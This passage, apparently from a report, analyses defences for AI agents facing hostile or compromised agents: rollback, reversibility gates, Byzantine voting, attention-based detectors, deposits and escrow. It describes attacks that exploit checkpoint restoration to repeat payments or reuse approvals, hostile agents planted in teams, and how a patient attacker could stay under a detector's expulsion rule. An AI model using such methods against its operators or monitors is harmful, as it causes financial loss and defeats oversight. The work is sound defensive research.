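Customers sometimes want things that nobody can undo, so blocking every action that looks hard to undo would produce false alarms of its own. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a gate that looks for a way to reverse each proposed action before allowing it. It scores a sequence by its least reversible step, so one irreversible step brings the whole score to zero. In tests with six language models on three kinds of simulated customer service, the gate raised the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations. It helped four of the six models with airline bookings, but on retail tasks it lowered the score of one of the stronger models from 0.38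 to 0.17. The task scores measure completed tasks and not the harm the gate prevented, so they can't show whether the gate was worthwhile overall.

### Accepting a stranger's edits

Suppose an agent maintains a software manual, and an unknown agent offers to edit it. The first agent loses 10, in arbitrary units, if it rejects a helpful edit, and nothing if it rejects a malicious one. If it accepts a malicious edit and has no checkpoint, it loses 190 because it has to rebuild the manual. With a checkpoint, it loses only 15, made up of 5 for restoring the old version and 10 for useful work that others have done since then and must repeat.

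| | Harmless stranger | Hostile stranger, no rollback | Hostile stranger, with rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the edit | 0 | −190 | −15 |
| Reject the edit | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The cost of a false alarm, a, is 10 in both cases. Without rollback, the cost of a missed threat, m, is 190, and the threshold is 10 / (10 + 190), or 5 percent. With rollback, m is 15 and the threshold is 10 / (10 + 15), or 40 percent.

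Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the stranger is hostile. Without rollback, accepting the edit loses an average of 38 and rejecting it loses 8, so the agent should reject it. With rollback, accepting it loses only 3, so the agent can accept the edit, watch what happens, and still be better off than it was without rollback.

The lost work in this example is a real problem. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. The first restored the whole file, which erased anything a colleague had written afterwards. The second restored the file only if nobody had edited it since the agent did. The third compared the original, the agent's version and the current version to remove only the agent's changes. It preserved a colleague's work in a separate paragraph but left the conflict unresolved when the two sets of edits overlapped. An agent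 that could always separate the edits would lose 5 instead of 15 in the example, and its threshold would rise to 67 percent.

After a rollback, the stranger goes unpunished and can try again. Ten accepted attacks with a loss of 15 each would add up to 150, almost as much as the loss from one attack without a checkpoint. Even an agent with good backups has to remember who abused its trust and raise its estimate of hostility.

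### Suspending a suspect agent

Instead of accepting or rejecting the edit, the agent could suspend the stranger's access while it checks. It can lift the suspension later, just as the bombers that took off on a warning could come home. Suppose the suspension loses 1 for the delay if the stranger is harmless, and 3 for the work of investigating if the stranger is hostile.

Compared with accepting the edit under rollback, suspending the stranger increases the loss by 1 if the stranger is harmless and reduces it by 12 if the stranger is hostile. The threshold for suspension is 1/13, or about 8 percent. Compared with suspension, outright rejection increases the loss by 9 if the stranger is harmless and reduces it by 3 if the stranger is hostile, so its threshold is 9/12, or 75 percent. With rollback but no option to suspend, the threshold for rejection would be 40 percent. Without rollback,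 the agent should suspend anyone with more than about a 0.5 percent chance of being hostile, which would be almost every stranger. Rollback reduces the loss from a missed threat enough that the agent can leave mildly suspicious strangers alone.

Security teams face this choice when someone may be using a stolen password to move from one computer to another inside a company. Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, designed an AI system to help them, with three levels of authority:

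- It can collect information, such as login records, without asking anyone.
- It can take reversible countermeasures, such as quarantining an inbox, once a language model has checked the evidence. Cutting off a live session also counts as reversible.
- It needs a person's approval for anything irreversible, such as destroying a login credential. Disconnecting a computer from the network also falls into this group.

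A technician can reconnect a computer, but a hospital or factory cannot recover the hours it spent without it. Vallabhaneni and colleagues therefore sensibly judged a countermeasure by its consequences as well as by whether someone can reverse the command. Even ending a session may be harder to undo than it looks. In Waghmare and Sufi's browser tests, text in a simple box could survive closing the tab, while a draft in a more elaborate editor could be lost.

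The design also requires the system to write a script for each countermeasure that lets a security analyst reverse it with one click. Before acting, the system must test the countermeasure on a simulated copy of the network to check that it won't cut off a server everyone depends on.

Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested how well the system detected attacks, using records of real network traffic in which testers had staged intrusions. On eight days of records not used in training, 91 percent of the activity it flagged was hostile, and it caught 87 percent of the hostile activity. The median time from the first warning to a written recommendation was 6.3 seconds. They also measured how quickly the system could load data, but they reported no test of the countermeasures or the reversal scripts, so the results don't show how much harm a false alarm would do.

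The description is also inconsistent about how much the system may do alone. One part lets it take reversible countermeasures automatically, while others require a person to approve any change to the network. Requiring approval for every change would lose much of the benefit of reversibility, because an intruder could keep moving while an analyst read the recommendation. The system must also find evidence from at least two sources before it reaches a verdict. That is a reasonable standard for destroying a credential, but if a suspension is easy to lift, the threshold formula justifies suspending the credential much earlier. The main danger of acting so early is that an attacker could deliberately set off false alarms to lock out legitimate users.

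### When going back causes new harm

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can make it repeat an action. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends someone $500 and then contacts a service the recipient controls. The service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The agent's software restores the last checkpoint, from before the payment, and the agent sends the $500 again.

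Banks guard against repeated requests by giving each payment a reference number and ignoring requests with a number they have already seen. A conventional program sends the same number when it retries, but a language model may rewrite the request with a new number, so the bank treats it as another payment. In a test with a simulated bank, Zheng and colleagues got a duplicate payment in all 10 runs that restored a checkpoint and in none of the 10 that did not.

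In this case the checkpoint gives a hostile agent an opportunity it would not otherwise have. Bob can repeat the trick, and each crash brings another payment. Adding rollback to reduce the harm from a missed threat could therefore increase that harm.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also make a used one-time approval usable again. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent carries it out. A dishonest employee then restores the agent to the moment just after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. Zheng and colleagues tried this twice against a server that checked only whether the approval was genuine, and it worked both times. When the server kept its own list of used approvals, it refused the reused ones. The record of an agent's actions therefore has to be kept where a rollback can't erase it.

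Zheng and colleagues proposed keeping a log of irreversible actions and checking each new request against it after a restoration. If the agent tried to repeat a payment, it would get the bank's original answer, and no money would move. They had not built this, but *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a system called Crab that uses stored answers in a similar way. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated actions or related faults in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

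A partial rollback can be dangerous even if it doesn't make the agent repeat an action. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that removes malicious code from a program, scans the result and records that it is clean. If someone then restores the old files but not the agent's memory, the malicious code is back, but the agent still has its record of a clean scan and may release the program. Wu and colleagues carried out this kind of attack on a real agent framework, along with others that caused a double payment and forwarded mail without permission.

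Rollback is also useless if the agent discovers the harm too late. Hermes, one of the agents Wu and colleagues studied, keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project by default, so a busy agent could lose its last clean copy before anyone noticed a problem. Suppose the agent in the manual example catches only 80 percent of malicious edits in time. Its average loss from accepting one is then 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 190 = 50, and its threshold falls from 40 to about 17 percent.

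Leaks similarly raise the average loss, even when the agent notices them immediately. If 5 percent of malicious edits also contained code that sent out a password, and each leak caused a loss of 1,000, the average loss from accepting a malicious edit would rise from 15 to 65. The threshold would then be 13 percent, even though the agent could restore every file. An agent that relies on rollback should therefore prevent strangers from accessing secrets.

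A system can also check what it sends out. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that requires approval for any outgoing message after an agent has read data, unless the recipient is on an approved list. They applied it to records of earlier runs, including 29 in which they could identify the harmful action. The rule would have required approval before all 29 of these actions, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that required approval before every change. The 11 extra cases all came from treating requests for web pages as possible leaks. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the new rule required only nine more approvals than the simpler one, but both required about 1.6 per run, enough that people might start approving requests without reading them.

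### How rare rollback is in research

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. Only 27 offered any form of rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The share with rollback rose from zero before 2025 to 9.5 percent in 2026.

Ding and colleagues call their count of 27 works an estimate. When two people independently classified a sample of the works, at least one of them marked 19 as offering rollback, but both marked only 11. The count also combines systems that correct an agent's memory, systems that compensate for a half-finished job and systems that undo effects in the outside world, which are the rarest. The 27 are 6 percent of all the works surveyed, which include benchmarks and background theory, so the figure is not the share of agents that have rollback. Several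 popular coding agents save checkpoints.

More seriously, Ding and colleagues found no work reporting how often agents recovered after someone corrupted their stored information, or what the recovery cost. An operator needs those figures to calculate m. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, likewise found that the evidence for practices such as agent rollback came mainly from code repositories and test environments, and it found only one study of agent applications in real use.

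Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 business survey in which 79 percent of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42 percent reported that agent failures had lost them revenue. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21 percent of them had done the first and reported the second.

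## Teams of AI agents with a compromised member

Rollback can't recover money from a thief, so it would be safer if a hostile agent could not make the payment alone. An operator can arrange this by giving the same job to several agents and acting only on an answer that enough of them share. This kind of resilience limits what a hostile member can do even if nobody knows which member is hostile, so it lowers the cost of a missed threat, m, in the threshold formula. Detection tries to identify the hostile member, which improves the estimate of p.

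### Outvoting a traitor

Engineers once assumed that three computers could tolerate a fault in one of them, since the other two would outvote it. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that this fails if the faulty computer can send different information to each of the others. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the result as a story about an army.

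A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and the commander or any lieutenant may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

With three generals, suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 reports being told to retreat. Lieutenant 1 can't tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave conflicting orders. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, Lieutenant 1 must obey the loyal commander, so he has to attack in both cases. But if the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 is in the same position and has to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

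Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander told him, then follows the majority of the three orders he has heard.

| Traitor | Lieutenant 1 hears | Lieutenant 2 hears | Lieutenant 3 hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3, who misreports an order to attack | attack, attack, retreat | attack, attack, retreat | (traitor) |
| The commander, who tells only Lieutenant 3 to retreat | attack, attack, retreat | attack, attack, retreat | attack, attack, retreat |

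Every loyal lieutenant attacks in both cases. In general, n computers can survive f arbitrary faults only if n is at least 3f + 1. For example, three generals cannot cope with one traitor, so six cannot cope with two. If six could, three generals could cope with one traitor by each playing the parts of two of the six.

The number of messages this method requires grows quickly. Four generals exchange nine messages to agree on one order, while seven generals guarding against two traitors exchange 156. Digital signatures prevent a traitor from misreporting what someone else said, and with them Pease and colleagues needed only 2f + 1 computers to tolerate f faulty ones.

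The guarantee covers only agreement, so if most of the loyal generals misread the enemy in the same way, they will agree on a bad plan. The bound is also useful only if faults are largely independent, since a single flaw shared by all the computers could make every one of them faulty at once. Careful operators therefore give each machine different software, a different password and a different administrator.

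### One bad member in different kinds of team

Language-model teams rarely follow such a strict procedure. In an early experiment, reported in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues planted one faulty agent in each of six existing team systems. They either changed the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes into its messages. They tested the teams on programming, mathematics, translation and judging other models' answers, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

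*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) later used the same two methods on teams running Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The paper mainly tests a detector, but it also measures the damage with the detector switched off. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of team lost, averaged over four tasks.

| Structure | Huang and colleagues, both methods | He and colleagues, changed instructions | He and colleagues, changed messages |
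|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy: some agents receive and combine the work of others | 5.5 | 17.7 | 20.1 |
| All-to-all: every agent talks to every other | 10.5 | 26.0 | 26.8 |
| Chain: each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7 | 27.3 | 22.3 |

The hierarchy lost the least each time, while the order of the other two varied. In their conclusion, Huang and colleagues report larger losses for the hierarchy, 9 and 12 percent, but still rank it first. They attribute this to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of the same answer and can notice when one is wrong, whereas the next agent in a chain sees only one version.

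That advantage depends on the top agent being honest. In two of the other systems, Huang and colleagues found that a faulty agent did more harm when it assigned work than when it carried work out. In MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, the team solved 27 percent of programming problems with a faulty engineer and 22 percent with a faulty product manager.

Huang and colleagues then tried two kinds of checking. They told members to challenge each other's work, and they added an inspector that read every message and corrected mistakes. The table shows the percentage of programming problems solved by a chain of agents that analysed, wrote and tested code.

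| Fault | No extra checks | Members challenge each other | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Changed instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Changed messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Together the checks recovered 96 percent of the loss from changed instructions and 93 percent of the loss from changed messages. But the inspector was always honest. A compromised inspector might do more harm than the faulty programmer it was there to catch, because it could rewrite any message.

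### Why agents should not rate themselves

The lieutenants could check an order only by asking each other. An agent can check a teammate's solution to a maths problem on its own, so a team working on such problems might survive more hostile members than the classical bound allows.

In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that teams of seven agents often reached the right answer with six faulty members. However, they used only ten questions for each task, and the faulty members were weaker models that often answered correctly. In one set-up, 63 percent of the team's initial answers to school maths problems were right, when at most one in seven could have been if the six faulty agents had always been wrong.

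They also proposed giving more weight to confident agents. One version estimates confidence from the model's internal activity, which an operator can't see in a stranger's agent. The other relies on each agent's own report of its confidence, so a hostile agent can claim to be certain.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested that weakness and proposed an alternative in which the agents receiving an answer judge it for themselves:

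1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer.
2. It reads the other agents' answers and scores those too.
3. It discards up to a fixed number of the worst answers, but only ones it scored below its own.
4. It revises its answer in light of the rest, then repeats the process.

The experiments ran for six rounds with teams of seven agents. The table shows how often a majority of the honest agents reached the right answer to competition-style maths problems. The ranges cover three patterns of connections between agents.

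| Honest agents | Hostile agents | Trusting stated confidence | Judging answers themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GPT-5.6-sol | 3 | 10% | 93% |
| 4 GPT-4o-mini, 2 GPT-3.5 | 1 | 38–49% | 78–79% |
| 4 Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 2 Qwen3-4B | 1 | 0% | 77–83% |

The first row also shows that discussion can do harm. Before the agents talked, all four copies of GPT-5.6-sol had the right answer to every problem and all three hostile agents were wrong, so a majority vote would have been right every time. Six rounds of discussion lowered the majority's accuracy to 93 percent, even with the better method.

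Discussion is more useful when some honest members are weak. On another set of maths problems, the accuracy of small open models rose from about 43 percent to between 55 and 60 percent after discussion, and their stronger teammates improved slightly.

Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of hostile behaviour, in which agents gave a weak model's answers and claimed complete confidence. A hostile agent that argued persuasively for a wrong answer might be more effective. An honest but overconfident agent can also defeat the method by discarding the answers that would have corrected it.

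### When there is no right answer to check

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group a random starting number and asked the group to agree on any one of them. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another, and a few lines of code could solve the task by picking the smallest. Even with no hostile member, groups of Qwen3 agents succeeded in only 42 percent of runs. The success rate fell from 47 percent for groups of four to 33 percent for groups of 16.

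When the instructions mentioned that hostile agents might be present, the success rate of the larger model, Qwen3-14B, fell from 75 to 59 percent, even though every agent was honest.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile agents to a group of eight honest ones. The hostile agents usually prevented any agreement and rarely produced a false one. They were told to prevent agreement, so the result doesn't show how well they could have steered the group toward a choice of their own. Failing to agree is fairly harmless when a group is deciding whether to delete a database, but not when it is deciding whether to shut out an intruder. Operators can avoid much of this trouble by using conventional software to pass messages and count votes, leaving only the judgements to the models.

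### Looking for the hostile member

The detector that He and colleagues built uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives more weight to some parts of a text than to others. They found that the pattern of attention changes when a message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. For each fault, they trained a simple statistical model to recognise the pattern inside Llama 3.1 8B. The detector blocks any message that scores too high for any fault.

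In most tests the detector caught between 77 and 90 percent of hostile messages and wrongly flagged 7 to 10 percent of clean ones. One attack tried to make the team refuse its tasks. Against an all-to-all team answering physics questions, it succeeded 94.6 percent of the time without the detector and 23.5 percent of the time with it. The detector helped less against an agent with changed instructions. On the same questions, the team's error rate was 40 percent with no attack, 68 percent under this attack and 48 percent under this attack with the detector.

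One clear advantage of detection over voting is that it doesn't need an honest majority. With three of four agents compromised, the detector still flagged at least 75 percent of hostile messages.

False alarms are harder to avoid. If the detector catches 85 percent of hostile messages and flags 8 percent of clean ones, and 1 percent of all messages are hostile, only about one in ten flagged messages is hostile. Blocking a single message by mistake usually does little harm, though the detector raised error rates by 1 to 4 points when there was no attack. Expelling an honest member is more serious, so He and colleagues removed an agent only if the detector had flagged more than 80 percent of its messages over the last 20 tasks. This rule caught every planted agent and expelled no honest ones.

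However, those planted agents misbehaved persistently. At the rates above, an agent that was hostile in half its messages would have fewer than half of its messages flagged. For more than 80 percent to be flagged on average, it would have to be hostile in about 94 percent of its messages. He et al. argue that the detector would still block most of a patient attacker's hostile messages, but they did not test such an attacker. An operator can't rely on the expulsion rule to stop an agent that behaves well until a single valuable betrayal, but a vote can stop that betrayal if the other members are honest and right.

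### Copies that fail together

The experiments changed one or a few members and left the others working normally. If the others are copies of one model, an input that misleads one may mislead them all, and voting won't help. To show how much this matters, the table gives the chance that a team has more failures than the classical bound allows when each agent has a 5 percent chance of failing. In the middle row, about half of each agent's risk comes from a flaw that makes every agent fail at once.

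| Source of failures | 1 agent | 4 agents, tolerating 1 failure | 7 agents, tolerating 2 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 5% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| About half from a shared flaw | 5% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| All from a shared flaw | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Using models from different companies should help, but several studies suggest that it helps less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random. On another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An operator who picks the most accurate models from several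 companies may therefore get less diversity than expected.

Shared errors also weaken reviewers. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded another, it often accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A reviewer from a different company is therefore a better choice, though it is still not independent.

Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* is a study of predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If n forecasts are equally accurate and each pair has an error correlation of r, their average is as good as the average of

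n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasts. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and adding any number of similar models could never raise that above 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 91 percent correctly. The weaker models probably account for part of that gap, but the models that got a question wrong also chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average, which made it hard for the others to outvote them.

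All of these figures cover mistakes that models made without being attacked. An operator facing a hostile agent most needs to know how often an attack that fools one model also fools another, and these figures don't measure that.

### What a vote cannot protect

A vote protects only the actions that depend on it. If any member can use the company's bank account alone, a hostile member can use it without winning a vote.

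Voting also does not protect secrets, and a larger team can make leaks more likely. If each agent has an independent 5 percent chance of being hostile, the chance that a hostile agent sees a password rises from 5 to 19 percent when four agents receive it instead of one. Agents that only need to check a result should therefore not receive the secrets used to produce it.

The operator must also control who joins. Four honest agents can outvote three hostile ones, but not if the attacker registers two more. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of agent teams, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that a limit on the fraction of hostile members is of little use unless the system defines who counts as a member. They also identify recovery after an attack as a major gap in existing defences.

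### The price of redundancy

For conventional software, fault tolerance can add very little delay. The file system in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) ran 3 percent slower than a standard one in normal operation, although it needed several computers to do the work of one.

Language models are slower and more expensive to run. Lee and colleagues' method needs n(1 + 2T) model calls for n agents and T rounds, or 91 calls for seven agents and six rounds. A simple vote among the same agents needs seven calls, which can all run at once. Delay is a particular problem when a leader proposes each answer, because several hostile leaders in a row can make the team restart repeatedly. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) proposes avoiding this by having several agents answer at the same time while others score the answers. Lee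 and colleagues object that this works poorly when the scores vary widely.

The value of redundancy depends on how much harm a failure would do and how much of the risk the agents share. Suppose each agent costs 1 unit to run and the chances of failure are those in the table above. Moving from one agent to four costs 3 more units, which is worthwhile if failures are independent and a failure would cost more than about 83 units. If about half the risk is shared, that threshold rises to about 140 units. Adding three more agents to those four would then be worthwhile only if a failure would cost more than 900 units, so the operator would usually do better to spend the money on reducing the shared risk.

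## Deposits, insurance and recourse between AI agents

A vote can protect a team from one of its own members, but an AI agent that hires a stranger's agent usually has to deal with it alone. If the hired agent takes the money and disappears, the victim has little to retaliate against. *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that nobody can sue an agent, and that an agent that breaks a contract risks little beyond termination. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), existing US law does not hold agents responsible. The victim has to pursue the person or company behind the agent, if it can find them.

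A penalty can do the job of a nuclear force that survives a surprise attack only if it can still be imposed after the victim is harmed. The simplest arrangement is for the stranger to leave a deposit with a third party before the deal. The main alternatives are escrow, insurance and signed records that a court or platform can act on.

### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose a client gains 10 from an honest deal and loses 90 if the provider cheats. If the chance of cheating is p, dealing is worthwhile when

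10 × (1 − p) > 90 × p, or p < 0.10

This is the usual threshold, with a false alarm costing 10 and a missed threat costing 90.

Now suppose the provider leaves a deposit of 70, and the third party pays it to the client in 90 percent of cases of cheating. In the other 10 percent, the client can't prove what happened. The client recovers 63 on average, so its expected loss when cheated falls to 27 and the limit on p rises to 10/37, or 0.27.

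This protects the client but doesn't deter cheating. If cheating brings in 90, the cheat still keeps 27 on average after forfeited deposits. Cheating is unprofitable only if 0.9 × D > 90, where D is the deposit, so the deposit must exceed 100.

| Deposit | Client's average loss from a cheat | Highest acceptable chance of cheating | Cheat's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10% | 90 |
| 70 | 27 | 27% | 27 |
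| 100 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The same deposit both deters the cheat and compensates the client here only because the cheat gains exactly what the client loses. A thief who could sell stolen data for 20 would not risk a deposit of 25, even if the theft cost the client 90. But if the thief stole the data anyway, the client would recover only 22.5 on average. A deposit also can't deter someone who has hijacked the provider's agent, because the agent's owner loses the money, but it does give the owner a reason to secure the agent.

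The third party has to lock a separate deposit for each deal. If a single deposit of 100 backed ten deals at once, a provider could cheat all ten clients, gain 900 and lose at most 100.

Deposits also give clients a reason to lie. Suppose dishonest clients win the deposit after 5 percent of honest deals. An honest provider then loses an average of 5 per deal on a deposit of 100, and may raise its price or refuse the work. The deposit also deters cheating less, because cheating raises the provider's chance of losing it by only 85 percentage points, from 5 to 90 percent. To deter cheating, the deposit would now have to exceed 106.

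### Escrow and the power of the evaluator

In escrow, the client pays a third party, who passes the money to the provider once the work is done. Escrow protects only the price. If the price made up 20 of the 90 the client could lose, and always came back after a cheat, the client would still lose 70, and the limit on p would rise only to 12.5 percent.

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, proposed a standard form of escrow for AI agents. It uses a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, and a smart contract, a program on that ledger that can hold money. A job goes through these steps:

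1. The client chooses a provider, a deadline and an evaluator to judge the work.
2. The client pays the agreed price into the contract and can no longer withdraw it.
3. The provider submits a reference to the finished work.
4. If the evaluator approves, the contract pays the provider. If the evaluator rejects the work, the contract refunds the client.
5. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger the refund.

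The evaluator's decision is final, and nobody can appeal. A client may act as its own evaluator, and could then take good work and refuse to pay for it.

The core design requires no deposit from the provider, which can leave the client's capital exposed. In one of the specification's examples, a client hires an agent to convert one digital currency into another. The contract holds the agent's fee, but an add-on program sends the client's capital directly to the agent. If the agent disappears, the client gets back only the fee. If the agent hands over the converted money and the evaluator then rejects the job, the add-on returns that money to the agent, not the client.

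Yang and colleagues observe that escrow also requires everyone to trust the evaluator, whom a cheat could bribe or secretly control. Developers in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread described a remedy in which evaluators put up deposits and are assigned to jobs by a partly random draw. They noted that an evaluator must stand to lose more than it could gain from corruption. If others discovered bribed verdicts half the time, for example, an evaluator would need a deposit of more than 180 to make a bribe of 90 unattractive. This remedy would also require someone to judge the evaluators.

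The proposal was still a draft, and there are few reports of its use. In the *ERC-8183* (2026) thread, one developer welcomed the first use they knew of outside a test network. Another reported that an evaluator with a deposit had gone live on a test network in April 2026. In a trial described there, Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek judged the same piece of work. Two approved it and one found the evidence insufficient, so the evaluator rejected it. These reports show that the software runs, but not how often its verdicts are right.

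Many agent payments have no escrow. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) describes x402, a payment standard for agents in which each payment is instant and irreversible. Its operators report hundreds of millions of payments. Such payments are adequate for small purchases of data, where a missed threat costs very little. For larger purchases, Coinbase and Shopify introduced an escrow contract in 2025 that lets the buyer reclaim the money after a set time. The time limit has to match the seller's schedule. Otherwise a hotel, for example, might still be holding a room after the buyer has reclaimed the money.

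### Insurance compensates the victim but spares the cheat

An insurer could pay the client the same average of 63 after an agent cheats. The client's loss would again fall to 27, but the cheating agent would keep the full 90, so insurance alone gives agents no reason to stop cheating.

The client also has to pay for the insurance. A premium that just covers the insurer's payouts is 63p per deal, so dealing is worthwhile when

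10 × (1 − p) − 27p − 63p > 0, or p < 0.10

This is the same limit as without any protection. Fairly priced insurance doesn't make a bad deal good on average, whereas the deposit raised the limit because the cheat paid for it. Insurance still helps an agent that a single loss of 90 would ruin, because it replaces a rare disaster with a small regular payment.

Insurance can also make the client careless. Suppose a background check costs 3 and reduces the chance of cheating from 15 to 5 percent. The check saves an uninsured client 9 on average, so it is worth buying. An insured client saves only 2.7 and should skip the check unless the insurer requires it or lowers the premium for it. A deposit that compensates the client equally well reduces the incentive to check by the same amount, but it also takes money from the cheat.

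*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining escrow, insurance and deposits. It distinguishes jobs in which the client risks only a fee from jobs in which the client must hand over money before anyone can check the result. Escrow is enough for the first kind. For the second, an insurer sets a premium and may require a deposit from the provider. In one example, an agent exchanges $10 of a client's money for Canadian dollars. The agent's $2 fee is held in escrow, the client pays a $0.20 premium and the agent deposits $1. If the agent fails in a way the policy covers, its deposit pays part of the loss and the insurer pays the rest.

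Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 such jobs, with an average failure rate of 15 percent. The insurer knew each provider's true failure rate and added a mark-up to the fair premium.

| Mark-up on the fair premium | Clients choosing insurance | Reduction in clients' losses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 61% |
| 100% | 13% | 24% |

With no mark-up, the insurer ended 1,412 in debt, but a 10 percent mark-up kept it solvent. When the insurer missed all the risk, it charged so little that 82 percent of clients bought insurance, and it lost 67,483.

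The loss figures leave out the premiums, so they overstate the reductions. With no mark-up, clients as a group could expect to pay about as much in premiums as the insurer paid out, so most of the real saving came from the deposits. Deposits did prevent some failures, but only because some providers refused to post them and their deals fell through. The simulation fixed each provider's failure rate in advance, so it can't show whether the prospect of losing a deposit makes a provider more honest.

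### Stolen payment cards and signed records

People already trust strangers with payment cards, partly because the law limits what they can lose. Since 1970, US federal law has capped a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50. The bank or the merchant bears the rest, and they are best able to detect fraud because they see far more transactions than any cardholder does. Debit card rules also discourage carelessness by limiting a customer's loss to $50 only if they report a stolen card within two business days. Customers who wait longer can lose $500 or more.

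Like insurance, the liability cap protects the cardholder without punishing the thief. A missed threat costs the cardholder little because the cap moves the loss to a company that can survive it and has a reason to prevent the next one.

Liability is less clear when an AI agent overspends. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions* explains that the rules for correcting errors and assigning liability assume a human payer. Under the debit rules, if a customer lends someone a card and that person spends too much, the bank can generally treat the payments as authorised until the customer tells it to stop them. If regulators treated agents the same way, the customer could bear the whole loss. The bank may also be unable to tell what went wrong. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent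 but not what the shopper had authorised.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 to provide that missing record. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the shopper signs one statement of what the agent may buy and another of what it may pay. A shopper who won't be present signs limits, and the agent then signs the exact purchase. The merchant and the payment companies use conventional software to check that purchase against the limits, because the protocol treats an agent as a potential attacker. Both sides also produce signed receipts.

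AP2 works with any means of payment and holds no money, so a purchase by card goes through the card network as usual. It aims to supply evidence that helps payment networks decide who is liable in a dispute, but the specification leaves the procedure to others. It also doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, where a victim might most need a clear record.

Signed records can settle whether an agent had permission to buy a laptop, but not whether the laptop works. Stone (2026) makes this point about cryptographic evidence in general in *ADRP*, a draft procedure for disputes between agents. A person or another program still has to inspect what was delivered. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends agreeing on an arbitrator and a cancellation period in advance for valuable deals, but warns that these remedies work only at human speed. An agent could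 cheat many more clients before an arbitrator read the first complaint.

AP2's specification includes no adoption figures. In September 2026, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reported that Visa and Mastercard had released their own products to manage the risks of agents and were working with Ant International on a shared way to identify them. The next day, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reported that many shoppers were still reluctant to let an agent spend their money.

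### When the victim is unsure who did it

A client in a dispute over a deal knows whom it hired, but the victim of a data leak or a break-in may have several suspects, and punishing the wrong one also does harm. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) models this problem with cyberattacks between states in mind.

The model has several potential attackers and one defender, and at most one of the attackers gets a chance to attack. The defender then sees imperfect evidence, so it may miss an attack, see one that never happened or blame the wrong attacker. The defender gains y by retaliating against the guilty attacker and loses 1 − y by retaliating against an innocent one. By the usual formula, with a = 1 − y and m = y, the defender should retaliate against a suspect when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − y.

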